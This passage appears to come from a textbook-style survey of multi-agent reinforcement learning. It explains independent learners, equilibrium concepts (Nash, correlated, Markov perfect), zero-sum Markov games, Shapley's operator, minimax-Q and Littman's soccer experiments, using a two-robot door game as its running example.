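How much a learning partner disturbs an agent's environment depends on how fast the partner's policy changes. Let $D$ be the largest shift in the others' action probabilities in any state, meaning the total probability that moves from some actions to others. Malenfant shows that the induced transition probabilities for any state and action then change by at most $2D$ in total, and the average rewards by at most $2 R_{\max} D$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. When robot 2's action probability changes from 0.25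 to 0.75, $D$ is 0.5, so the bounds are 1 for the transitions and 2 for the rewards. The actual changes are 1 and 1.5.

A small change in the partner's behavior can still change the best response, but then failing to switch loses little payoff. If robot 2 drifts from 0.49 to 0.51, robot 1 should switch from going to waiting, and it loses only 0.044 if it doesn't. An independent learner can therefore cope with a partner that changes slowly, as long as it keeps up. Malenfant's guarantee supports this, since it shows that a pattern shared by most of an agent's successful episodes lasts for a number of episodes inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate.

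### Partners that react to this agent

So far we have assumed only that robot 2's policy changes over time. When robot 2 is learning, its policy changes in response to what robot 1 does, so robot 1 has some control over the policy robot 2 eventually learns.

Suppose robot 2 currently goes with probability 0.75 and is still learning. In the induced MDP, robot 1's best policy is to wait, with an expected return of 0.968. Robot 2 then learns that robot 1 always waits and settles on always going, so robot 1 earns 1 per episode from then on. If robot 1 always goes, robot 2 gets $-10$ for always going and 1 for always waiting. A competent learner will switch to waiting, and robot 1 will then earn 2 per episode. If the switch took ten episodes, with robot 2 staying at 0.75 until then, robot 1 would earn about 17 less in total than by waiting, and would make up the difference over about 17 more episodes.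 Solving the induced MDP can't account for this benefit, because the induced MDP holds robot 2's policy fixed.

Garrido-Merchán cites a sharper case, William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 result on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player whose strategy depends only on the previous round can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. An opponent that adapts to maximise its own return then ends up behaving as the strategy's designer intended. Learning-aware agents, which anticipate how their partners will update, use the same kind of influence.

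### Why people use independent learners anyway

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) point out in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that independent learning requires only each agent's own feedback, whereas collecting everyone's information in one place can be impossible when bandwidth is limited, delays matter or the data is private. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that existing single-agent code works unchanged. It calls the approach "useful but dangerous" because the update looks familiar but rests on a false assumption. Practitioners often stabilise it, for instance by training one shared network for all agents or by labelling stored experience with the stage of training it came from.

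Theoretical guarantees are limited and mostly cover special classes of games. Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games*, warn that an independent learner may converge poorly, and that its policy can be unsatisfactory even if it converges. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove, under a complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm lets independent learners reach even a weak form of equilibrium to high accuracy in every general-sum game.

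Littman wrote in 1994 that training two Q-learners against each other was "not mathematically justified" and that in practice both could stop improving too early, but also that other researchers had reported "amazing success" with it. In Littman's own soccer experiment, a Q-learner trained against another Q-learner won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-built one. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it. Because the opponent was frozen, the challenger's problem was an MDP, for which Q-learning is mathematically justified. The frozen policy lost all of roughly 1,200 completed games to the challenger.

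### Hunters and prey, 1993 and 2026

The classic comparison is by Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who put Q-learning hunters on a grid with randomly moving prey. Each hunter saw only nearby prey. Tan compared hunters that ignored one another with hunters that cooperated in various ways:

- **Sharing what they saw.** This helped when the hunters could see far enough. When they were short-sighted it slowed learning, because a hunter could not keep a prey in view long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.
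- **Sharing policies or successful episodes.** The hunters learned faster but ended up no better than independent ones.
- **Hunting prey that only two hunters together could catch.** Independent hunters each ran at the nearest prey, often not the same one, and their results kept fluctuating. Hunters that could also see their partner started more slowly, because they had many more states to explore, and then overtook them. They won even with a single prey on the grid, when running straight at it might seem to be enough.

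The joint hunt is weaker evidence against independent learning than people often take it to be. The hunters that could see their partner still ran Q-learning separately, each with its own table, and the main difference was the state. Tan's explanation was that an independent hunter could not tell whether its partner was nearby or far away. That is a problem of hidden information, not of a partner whose behavior changes as it learns.

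Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning on a similar task, in which two predators chased two prey that were also learning. Central Q-learning keeps one table per team over its 25 joint actions and learns from the team's total reward. The experiments used grids of 5×5 and 8×8 squares, for 200,000 episodes each. Central learners did worse than independent learners in both roles on both grids. As predators they took up to 18.2 steps longer to make their captures, and as prey they were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner.

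That result is limited because one predator could catch a prey alone, so the task never required the predators to cooperate, as Tan's joint hunt did. It is also limited because the agents visited only about half of the possible states on the larger grid. In most of the situations they met, they had never tried the action their table rated highest, so the rule for breaking ties between untried actions mattered a lot. When teams of the same kind played each other on that grid, changing the rule reversed which method had the shorter episodes in four of six settings. The small grid gives better evidence, but the independent predators had weaknesses there too. With unlimited stamina, new prey trained against frozen copies of them survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey.

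Results with neural networks are also mixed. In three scenarios of *TABX* (2026), a simulator of team battles, independent learners using the algorithm PPO beat a version trained with information from all the agents. Among methods that learn action values, though, independent Q-learning lost in several scenarios to QMIX, which uses a network to combine the agents' separate values into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises.

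## What counts as a solution: from optimal policies to equilibria

Papers on multi-agent learning often copy their goal from the MDP: each agent should maximise its own expected return. In an MDP this defines a solution, because anyone can compute the value of a given policy, compare it with $V^*$ and decide whether the policy is optimal. In the door game the same test has no answer, because a policy such as "always go" has no value until the other robot's policy is known. Albrecht, in the blog post from UoE Agents, calls the goal ill-posed for this reason and recommends stating it over all the policies at once:

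$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i}}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

This condition defines a Nash equilibrium, where $\pi_{-i}$ again stands for the others' policies. Game theorists also use weaker and stronger conditions, which differ mainly in what the agents can expect of one another. With a single agent, all of these conditions reduce to requiring an optimal policy.

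### What an agent can get alone

A best response is the closest relative of an optimal policy, but an agent needs to know the others' policies to compute it.

The security value, or minimax value, needs no such knowledge. It is the highest return that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

$$\underline{V}_i(s) = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i^{\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}}(s).$$

At the door, robot 1 can guarantee $10/11 = 0.909$ by going with probability 1/13 on each step. It gets exactly that whether robot 2 always goes or always waits, and no other behaviour of robot 2 can push it lower. Robot 1 cannot guarantee more, because it can get at most 0.909 if robot 2 tosses a fair coin on every step to decide whether to go.

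The guarantee does not take the other agent's rewards into account. Robot 2 has no reason to collide with robot 1, since it would lose too, yet the security policy assumes the worst case. If both robots play this policy, each gets 0.909, but either could get 1.901 by always going instead. The security value suits games with opposite rewards, where the other agent gains most from the worst case.

### Nash equilibrium and Markov perfect equilibrium

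Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* introduced equilibrium for any number of players, originally for games played once. In a Markov game, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The agents randomise independently, with no shared signal.

A stationary equilibrium also withstands agents that remember everything, because memory is useless in an induced MDP.

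The door game has exactly three stationary equilibria. Each robot's best response is to go if the other goes with probability less than one half, and to wait if that probability is greater than one half. At exactly one half, going and waiting are equally good. The equilibria are therefore the two in which one robot always goes and the other always waits, and the one in which both go with probability one half.

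| | Robot 1's return | Robot 2's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 always goes, robot 2 always waits | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot 1 always waits, robot 2 always goes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each tosses its own fair coin on every step | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1.818 |

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the last row, each robot gets only what it could have guaranteed on its own. If both went with probability one quarter, each would get 1.143, but then either could raise its own return to 1.613 by always going.

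Whether a pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium can also depend on where the game starts. Suppose robot 1 starts in a corridor, where it can leave for a reward of 1.5 or walk to the door for 0, and robot 2 has nothing to decide until both are at the door. Robot 1 plans to leave, and both robots plan to go on every step if they ever reach the door. Robot 1 would not gain by changing its plan, since walking to the door and waiting there would earn it only $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Robot 2 would not gain either, because its plan is never used. The plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium from the corridor, but not from the door, where each robot would lose 10 and either could get 1 by waiting instead.

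A Markov perfect equilibrium rules this out. It is a joint policy in which each agent's behaviour depends only on the current state and is a best response from every state, including states that play never reaches. Game theorists call this kind of requirement subgame perfection, and Garrido-Merchán matches it with Bellman's principle of optimality. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) shows that the starting distribution does not matter as long as play has some chance of starting in every state. In the example, the robots' plans at the door would matter if they had even a small chance of starting there.

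Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, describe a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. A past collision at the door does not matter in this sense, because the same rewards and transitions apply afterwards, but robots with memory can still base their choices on it. Suppose they agree that robot 1 goes first after a collision and robot 2 goes first after both have waited. There is then an equilibrium in which robot 1 goes on the opening step with probability 2/13 and robot 2 with probability 11/13. It is worth 0.985 to robot 1 and 1.677 to robot 2. The strategies in this equilibrium are not Markov, because they depend on past events that do not affect later rewards or transitions.

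### Equilibria with a shared signal

The robots could also coordinate by watching one public coin flip before they start. On heads, robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits, and on tails they swap. Each gets 1.5 on average. Neither gains by deviating, because the robot whose turn it is to go gets 2, and the other would cause a collision if it went too. The rewards can never total more than 3, so no arrangement that treats the robots equally can give them more.

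In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint policy at random and tells each agent only its own part. Following the instruction must be a best response for every instruction an agent can receive, given what the agent can infer from it about the others' parts.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires less. Each agent decides whether to follow the mediator before it hears anything. If $\sigma$ is the distribution from which the mediator draws, the condition is

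$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma}\big[V_i^{\pi}(s)\big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_i'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma}\big[V_i^{\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i}}(s)\big] \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

The maximum covers policies with memory, since an agent that ignores the mediator can still learn from what the others do.

A slightly faulty dispatcher shows the difference between the two concepts. With probability 0.475 it sends robot 1 through and tells robot 2 to wait, with probability 0.475 it does the reverse, and with probability 0.05 it tells both to wait forever. A robot that always obeys gets $0.475 \times 2 + 0.475 \times 1 = 1.425$ on average. A robot that ignores the dispatcher does best by waiting one step and then going if the door is still free, which gives $0.475 \times 1 + 0.525 \times 1.8 = 1.42$. Obeying is better, so the scheme is a CCE.

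It is not a correlated equilibrium. When a robot hears "wait", its partner may have heard the same, so obeying is worth 0.905, while waiting one step before going is worth 1.076. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say no-regret self-play, a family of learning procedures, reaches correlated equilibria, although it reaches only coarse ones.

Every Markov perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which an agent's instruction gives it no information about the others' instructions. Every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, because an agent that wants to obey each instruction also wants to obey on average. The corridor, the public coin and the faulty dispatcher show that none of the converses holds. In all of these equilibria an agent gets at least its security value, because it could always switch to its security policy.

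The timing of the signals matters in a game with many steps. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In a sunspot equilibrium, the agents see one public signal before play, as with the coin. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent gets one private signal before play. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, each agent gets a new private signal at every stage, which can depend on what has happened so far. Each later arrangement includes the one before it as a special case and needs more communication.

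### Choosing among equilibria

An MDP can have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, and an agent that follows one in some states and another elsewhere still acts optimally. Equilibria lack both properties. The robots at the door disagree about which of the two deterministic equilibria is better, and combining one robot's part of the first with the other robot's part of the second doesn't give an equilibrium. If each robot plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go forever and get $-10$. If each plays its part in the equilibrium the other prefers, both wait forever and get 0.

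This is the problem of equilibrium selection. The definition of an equilibrium assumes that agents already have correct expectations of one another, so something else has to create those expectations. This could be a traffic light, a period of joint training, or a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first.

Without some such difference or a shared signal, two identical robots that run the same program and use stationary policies have the same probability of going. The only equilibrium in which those probabilities match is the one worth 0.909, which is the worst of the three for both robots.

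In the team version of the door game, the robots no longer disagree, but they still have to choose which of them goes. A planner that controls both robots solves an MDP over joint actions, finds that the optimal value is 3 and picks either of two optimal joint actions. Two separate robots that know this value still don't know which of them should go. Garrido-Merchán describes the reduction to an MDP as preserving the optimal value but losing the information about what each agent will select.

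### Why an equilibrium always exists under discounting

Fink (1964), *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that every finite Markov game with discounting has an equilibrium in stationary policies. Only the first of the proof's two stages resembles the theory of MDPs.

Given a stationary joint policy $x$, each agent faces an induced MDP when the other agents' policies are held at $x$. The Bellman operator of that MDP is a contraction, so the agent has a unique best-response value in every state. A stationary policy achieves these values exactly when it mixes only over the agent's best actions in each state. Any weighted average of such policies does the same, so the agent's set of stationary best responses is convex. The set $\varphi(x)$ consists of the joint policies in which every agent plays one of its stationary best responses to $x$.

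An equilibrium is a joint policy that belongs to its own response set, $x \in \varphi(x)$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if three conditions hold:

- The joint policies form a closed, bounded and convex set.
- Each $\varphi(x)$ is non-empty and convex.
- Limits of best responses are best responses to the limit.

Fink checks the last condition using the continuity of the best-response values.

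The door game illustrates the argument. Robot 1's best response is "always go" when the probability that robot 2 goes is below one half, and "always wait" when it is above. At exactly one half every mixture is optimal, so a plot of robot 1's best response against this probability has a vertical segment there. Robot 2's curve is the mirror image, and the two cross at the three equilibria. Without randomisation the vertical segment would be missing, and in some games the curves would then never meet.

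In an MDP, the contraction argument also shows that the optimal value is unique and that iteration finds it. Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique or how to find it. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) proves that computing a stationary equilibrium of an $n$-player discounted game is complete for FIXP, a class of hard fixed-point problems.

Fink let each agent have its own discount factor. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, replaced finite action sets with compact ones, such as all speeds between two limits. Rewards in Takahashi's game are not discounted, but the game has at least a fixed positive chance of stopping at every step. Takahashi looked for a fixed point in the values and policies together, whereas Fink worked out the values first. In both proofs the agents respond optimally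 from every state, so the resulting equilibria are Markov perfect.

Barakat and colleagues give a newer proof using Brouwer's theorem, which applies to continuous functions rather than sets of responses. They have each agent adjust its policy slightly in the direction that raises its own return, and show that the joint policies left unchanged are exactly the Nash equilibria. The main step is showing that an agent with no improving direction is already playing a best response.

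The theorems can fail when there is a continuum of states, as Levy (2013) showed with counterexamples in *Discounted stochastic games with no stationary Nash equilibrium*. But according to *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013), a broad class of such games has a stationary correlated equilibrium if all players observe a public random signal before each stage.

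### Long-run averages: still open beyond two players

If agents care about their average reward over an unlimited future, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, even in a finite game (*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, 2025). The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day one player picks 0 or 1 and the other tries to predict the number, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The first time the predictor predicts 1, that day's score repeats forever.

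A predictor with a stationary policy cannot guarantee a score above 0. If it never says 1, the opponent can always pick 1, and the predictor is always wrong. If it says 1 with any positive probability, the opponent can always pick 0, and the score is eventually fixed at 0. But a predictor that keeps track of the opponent's past picks can guarantee almost 1/2, which is the value of the game.

The Big Match also shows why letting $\gamma$ approach 1 doesn't extend the discounted theorem to the undiscounted case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the predictor's optimal stationary policy says 1 with probability 1/11. This probability shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, and in the limit the predictor never says 1, which guarantees a payoff of only 0. MDPs don't have this problem. Neyman notes that a single decision maker can use one stationary policy for the distant future even when its patience is slightly uncertain,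 whereas players in a game may need to remember the past.

The usual goal for long horizons is a uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a payoff such that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a single joint policy, possibly with memory, brings the agents within $\varepsilon$ of it in every sufficiently long game, and no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating in any of those games. Mertens and Neyman proved that such a payoff exists for two players with opposite rewards in 1981, and Vieille proved it for any two-player game in 2000. For more than two players, existence has been proved only in special cases. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved it for games of perfect information in 1997, and Solan for three-player games with a single non-final state in 1999.

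*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) extended the list to some games with any number of players. In these games all rewards are 0 until play ends and positive when it does. The theorem also requires that, from some of the joint actions that keep the game going, play ends only if several players change their actions together. In 2026 Neyman still called the general question, whether every finite stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, a foundational open problem. Uniform extensive-form correlated equilibria do exist in every finite stochastic game, so the difficulty comes from requiring the players to act without shared signals.

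### Is equilibrium the right target?

Even where an equilibrium exists, it may be the wrong thing to learn. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) asked, "What justifies the focus on (e.g., Nash) equilibrium?" They mainly criticized Nash-Q, Hu and Wellman's version of Q-learning for general-sum games. Nash-Q replaces the maximum in the update with each agent's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the current stage game, the one-step game whose payoffs are immediate rewards plus discounted future values.

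Shoham, Powers and Grenager argued that a Nash equilibrium has no prescriptive force. Agents can use it to decide when to stop learning, but not to decide what to do before then. If there are several equilibria, the agents need an oracle to choose one, and agents with such an oracle hardly need to learn to coordinate. The objection also applies to correlated equilibria, because the signal that the computation assumes may not exist when the agents act.

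Their alternative, which they called the AI agenda, is to design the best learner for a specified class of partners. Suppose that half of the partners a robot meets at the door always go and the other half always wait. The best policy is to wait one step and then go if the door is still free, which earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 1.4$. This policy is not part of any stationary equilibrium, but it follows directly from the description of the partners. A different mix of partners would change the answer.

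They returned to the subject in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) with a small game that the same two players play repeatedly. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up whatever the column player does, so the one-shot equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the row player 2. But if the row player keeps choosing Up, an attentive column player learns to answer with Right, and the row player then earns 3. An algorithm that converges to the equilibrium of the stage game would earn only 2.

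Shoham and colleagues' other example was a 2005 rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants. The equilibrium policy is to pick each throw with probability one third, but according to them, the winners of such tournaments are never equilibrium players. This is weak evidence because it comes from human players in short matches, and they acknowledged its humor. They also limited their criticism, noting that equilibria are more instructive when the stage game is simple and repeated many times, and that approximate equilibria had already helped people build strong poker programs. Programs of this kind beat leading professionals in 2017.

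The objection about prescriptive force fails in two-player poker because the game is zero-sum. Shoham, Powers and Grenager exempted the security policy from the objection because it guarantees a minimum return against any opponent. Littman defends learning such a policy and then keeping it fixed. Critics had asked why an agent should not keep adapting. Littman allows that continual learning has its place, but thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit, as researchers do in the rest of machine learning.

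On general-sum games, Littman comes close to agreeing with the critics, writing in the retrospective that "it's not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved". Garrido-Merchán also considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate learning target in these games.

The best defence of equilibrium is implicit in Albrecht's recommendation. A learning problem needs a checkable condition, and the AI agenda has one only after somebody has listed the possible partners. If those partners are also learning, the list has to include agents designed to do well against the agent being trained. Shoham, Powers and Grenager conceded that describing the class of partners leads back to game-theoretic notions, and that competing algorithms might well evolve towards an equilibrium. They doubted only that this would help anyone design an agent.

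## Competition between two agents with opposite rewards

In the door example, the security policy was too pessimistic because robot 2 had nothing to gain from a collision. That pessimism is justified in a zero-sum game, where the agent maximises a single reward function $R$ and the opponent minimises it. Much of the theory of MDPs still holds in this case, but the agent may have to randomise its actions.

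### Rock-paper-scissors and its linear program

In rock-paper-scissors a win earns 1, a loss $-1$ and a draw 0. An agent that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper, so its discounted return is $-10$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Any deterministic rule can do this badly, even one that bases each throw on everything that has happened so far, because an opponent that knows the rule can work out the next throw and beat it.

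In an MDP each action has a fixed value, and no average of those values exceeds the largest. In rock-paper-scissors the value of a throw depends on the opponent's choice, and the opponent can choose whatever does best against the agent's probabilities. Littman finds the best probabilities with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. The agent chooses probabilities $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$, which add up to 1, and makes its guaranteed score $v$ as large as possible subject to

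$$\begin{aligned}
p_P - p_S &\ge v && \text{(against rock)}\\
p_S - p_R &\ge v && \text{(against paper)}\\
p_R - p_P &\ge v && \text{(against scissors)}
\end{aligned}$$

Each line gives the agent's average score against one throw. No separate line is needed for an opponent that mixes its throws, because the agent's score against it is an average of these three. Adding the lines gives $0 \ge 3v$, so the agent cannot guarantee more than 0. When $v = 0$, the lines imply $p_P \ge p_S \ge p_R \ge p_P$, so all three probabilities are 1/3.

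The best mixture can be uneven. Suppose a win with rock pays 2 and the loser loses 2. An agent that plays each move with equal probability now loses an average of 1/3 per round to an opponent that always plays rock. The linear program gives rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4, which again guarantees an expected reward of 0. The agent plays rock less often even though it pays more, because it has to play paper more often to guard against the opponent's rock.

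The opponent can also solve a linear program to find the lowest score to which it can hold the agent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two programs have the same answer, called the value of the game. If one side's policy guarantees at least the value and the other side's policy concedes at most the value, the two policies together produce exactly the value. Any optimal policy for one side is therefore in equilibrium with any optimal policy for the other. This means the two sides can choose policies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, unlike the two robots at the door, which collided forever because each picked its favourite equilibrium.

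### Shapley's operator

Shapley extended this from one matrix to a whole Markov game. Write $\operatorname{val}(M)$ for the value of the matrix game $M$, and let $o$ be the opponent's action. Given a guess $V$ at the values of the states, Shapley's operator $Z$ builds the stage game at each state and takes its value:

$$(ZV)(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,o}\Big[ R(s,a,o) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,o)\, V(s') \Big].$$

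If the opponent has only one action, the value of the matrix is its largest entry, and $Z$ is Bellman's operator.

To show that $Z$ is still a $\gamma$-contraction, take two matrices $M$ and $N$ whose matching entries differ by at most $\delta$. Let the agent use its optimal mixture for $N$ in the game $M$. Against any action of the opponent, the agent's average payoff in $M$ is within $\delta$ of its average payoff in $N$, which is at least $\operatorname{val}(N)$, so $\operatorname{val}(M) \ge \operatorname{val}(N) - \delta$. Swapping $M$ and $N$ gives the reverse bound, so the values of two matrix games differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries. At any state, the stage games built from two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $\gamma\,\|V - W\|$ in any entry, for the same reason as in an MDP, so $\|ZV - ZW\| \le \gamma\,\|V - W\|$.

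By Banach's theorem, $Z$ then has a unique fixed point $V^*$, and applying $Z$ repeatedly converges to it at the same guaranteed rate as in an MDP. Each iteration requires solving one linear program per state instead of taking one maximum.

The fixed point $V^*$ is also the expected discounted return that the agent can guarantee. If the agent plays its optimal stage-game mixture in every state, then the immediate reward plus the discounted $V^*$ of the next state has an expected value of at least $V^*(s)$, whatever the opponent does, with or without memory. Adding this up over the steps, as for an MDP, shows that the agent's expected return from any starting state $s_0$ is at least $V^*(s_0)$. By the same argument, the opponent can hold the agent to at most $V^*(s_0)$. Both sides therefore have optimal stationary policies, though not necessarily deterministic ones.

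The door's security value comes from the same equation, with robot 2 cast as an opponent that only wants robot 1 to do badly. At the fixed point, 0.909, robot 1's stage game is

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −0.182 | 2 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 1 | 0.818 |

The optimal mixture is robot 1's security policy. Starting from 0, the operator produces 0.5, 0.725 and 0.826 in its first three rounds.

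For a game with two states, suppose the players alternate between ordinary rock-paper-scissors, whose value is 0, and a version that adds 1 to the agent's reward on every throw, whose value is 1. The state changes after every round, whatever they play. The continuation then adds the same constant to every entry of a stage game, so the best mixture remains 1/3 each and the values satisfy

$$V_0 = 0 + 0.9\,V_1, \qquad V_1 = 1 + 0.9\,V_0.$$

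The solution is $V_1 = 1/(1 - 0.81) = 5.263$ and $V_0 = 4.737$. When both values start at zero, the larger of the two errors falls from 5.263 to 4.737, then 4.263, then 3.837. Each round multiplies this error by exactly 0.9, so the guaranteed rate is the best that holds for all games.

Faster methods carry over less well from MDPs to Markov games. Policy iteration, a standard method for MDPs, computes the exact value of the current policy from linear equations and then switches to better actions, so each round improves on the last. In a game, evaluating the agent's policy against its worst case means solving a whole MDP for the opponent. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969) avoided this by holding the opponent's policy fixed during evaluation, but their method can loop forever. Filar and Tolwinski (1991) modified it and published a proof that their version converges. *Convergence of Fast Policy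 Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) shows that the proof is wrong and that the modified method can also loop, even in small games. Badger, Huang and Petrik add a correction step that guarantees convergence, and in their tests the resulting method ran several orders of magnitude faster than the other methods with a guarantee. It also solves robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities.

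### Minimax-Q, line by line

Shapley's operator needs $T$ and $R$, but Littman's minimax-Q learns without them, as Q-learning does in an MDP. For each state $s$, it stores a value $V(s)$, a mixed policy $\pi(s,\cdot)$ and an entry $Q(s,a,o)$ for each pair of actions $a$ and $o$.

1. Set every $Q(s,a,o)$ and every $V(s)$ to 1, give all actions equal probability, and set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1.
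2. In state $s$, pick a random action with a small fixed probability. Otherwise draw the action from $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
3. Observe the reward $r$, the opponent's action $o$ and the next state $s'$, and update one entry: $Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$.
4. Solve the linear program for the matrix $Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)$, and store the resulting mixture as $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
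5. Set $V(s)$ to the score that this mixture guarantees.
6. Multiply $\alpha$ by a number slightly below 1.

The random actions in step 2 matter because the linear program can drop an action after a single loss. Suppose the agent plays repeated rock-paper-scissors with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and on its first throw rock loses to paper. The entry for rock against paper falls from 1 to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1 + 0.9) = 0.45$. The other entries are still 1, so the linear program stops using rock. At that point, the agent can throw rock only by acting at random.

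Because the table records the opponent's action, its data do not become outdated when the opponent learns, as an independent learner's data do. The next state and reward for a given $s$, $a$ and $o$ keep the same distribution, since $T$ and $R$ do not change. The opponent's policy affects only how often each combination occurs.

Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. Littman recalls in the retrospective that Csaba Szepesvári later helped work out general conditions for convergence, which minimax-Q satisfies and which also settled the convergence of several other learning rules. The bound on how much a matrix game's value can change lets $\operatorname{val}$ replace the maximum.

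### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on the four-by-five soccer grid. Player A scores by carrying the ball into the left goal, and player B by carrying it into the right goal. Each goal is worth one point. After a goal, the players return to their starting squares and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball. The discount factor is 0.9, so earlier goals count for more.

In soccer, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player must randomise so that its opponent cannot predict its moves. A player that runs into its opponent loses the ball, so a defender that can predict the attacker can block it forever. In one position Littman describes, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

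Littman trained four policies for one million steps each. MR is minimax-Q trained against an opponent that moves at random, and MM is minimax-Q trained against another minimax-Q learner. QR and QQ replace minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. All learners moved at random a fifth of the time, and the learning rate fell from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

Littman then fixed each policy and tested it for 100,000 steps against each of three opponents: a random player, a hand-built deterministic policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger trained by Q-learning to beat the policy being tested. Each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate discounting. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

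| Opponent | MR | MM | QR | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 (6,500) | 99.3 (7,200) | 99.4 (11,300) | 99.5 (8,600) |
| Hand-built policy | 48.1 (4,300) | 53.7 (5,300) | 26.1 (14,300) | 76.3 (3,300) |
| Its own challenger | 35.0 (4,300) | 37.5 (4,400) | 0.0 (5,500) | 0.0 (1,200) |

The policies scored almost the same against the random player, and their ranking against the hand-built policy is misleading. QQ scored 76.3% there because it happened to learn a defence that was perfect against that one opponent. Littman thought that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the order of QQ and QR. The tests against the challengers revealed a weakness that the first two tests missed. Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

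The minimax-Q policies should have broken even, because the game is fair. MM lost 62.5% of 4,400 games, far more than chance would explain, though Littman called it beatable "but only barely so". One million steps were evidently too few, since they allow only about 53 updates per entry in a table of 19,000 entries, compared with 263 for the smaller Q-learning table. The learning rate had also fallen to 0.1 by the halfway point, so entries first reached late could barely move from their starting value of 1. Even in an unlimited run, that schedule would not have satisfied Watkins and Dayan's conditions, which require the sum of the rates to be infinite, because the rates add up to only about 217,000.

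The challenger test is a sound way to measure a policy's weakness, but it gives only a lower limit on that weakness, because a better-trained challenger might win more often. Since the policy was frozen and the rules were known, value iteration on the opponent's 760-state MDP would have given the exact worst case.

In the retrospective, Littman reports criticisms of the design. An opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to show the learner the whole state space, so a minimax-Q learner may see only a small part of it and then play very badly in the tests. R-Max, a later algorithm, addresses this by building a model of the game and assuming that every state it has not visited often enough gives the largest possible reward. The learner therefore seeks out unfamiliar states, and it plays near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. William Uther proposed a hexagonal field because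 play on the rectangular one tends to stay in the middle. Littman concedes that the experiments were small and that the 1994 paper offered no guarantees.

### Self-play

MM and QQ learned by self-play, in which a learner trains against a copy of itself or another learner of the same kind. Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games because optimal policies are interchangeable. If both learners reach optimal policies, no opponent can exploit either of them, even one they never trained against.

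QQ failed because the players move simultaneously. In turn-based games some deterministic policy is optimal, so a learner that takes maxima and minima does not need to randomize its moves. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the same years as Littman's paper, learned this way, as did DeepMind's later Go program, AlphaGo Zero.

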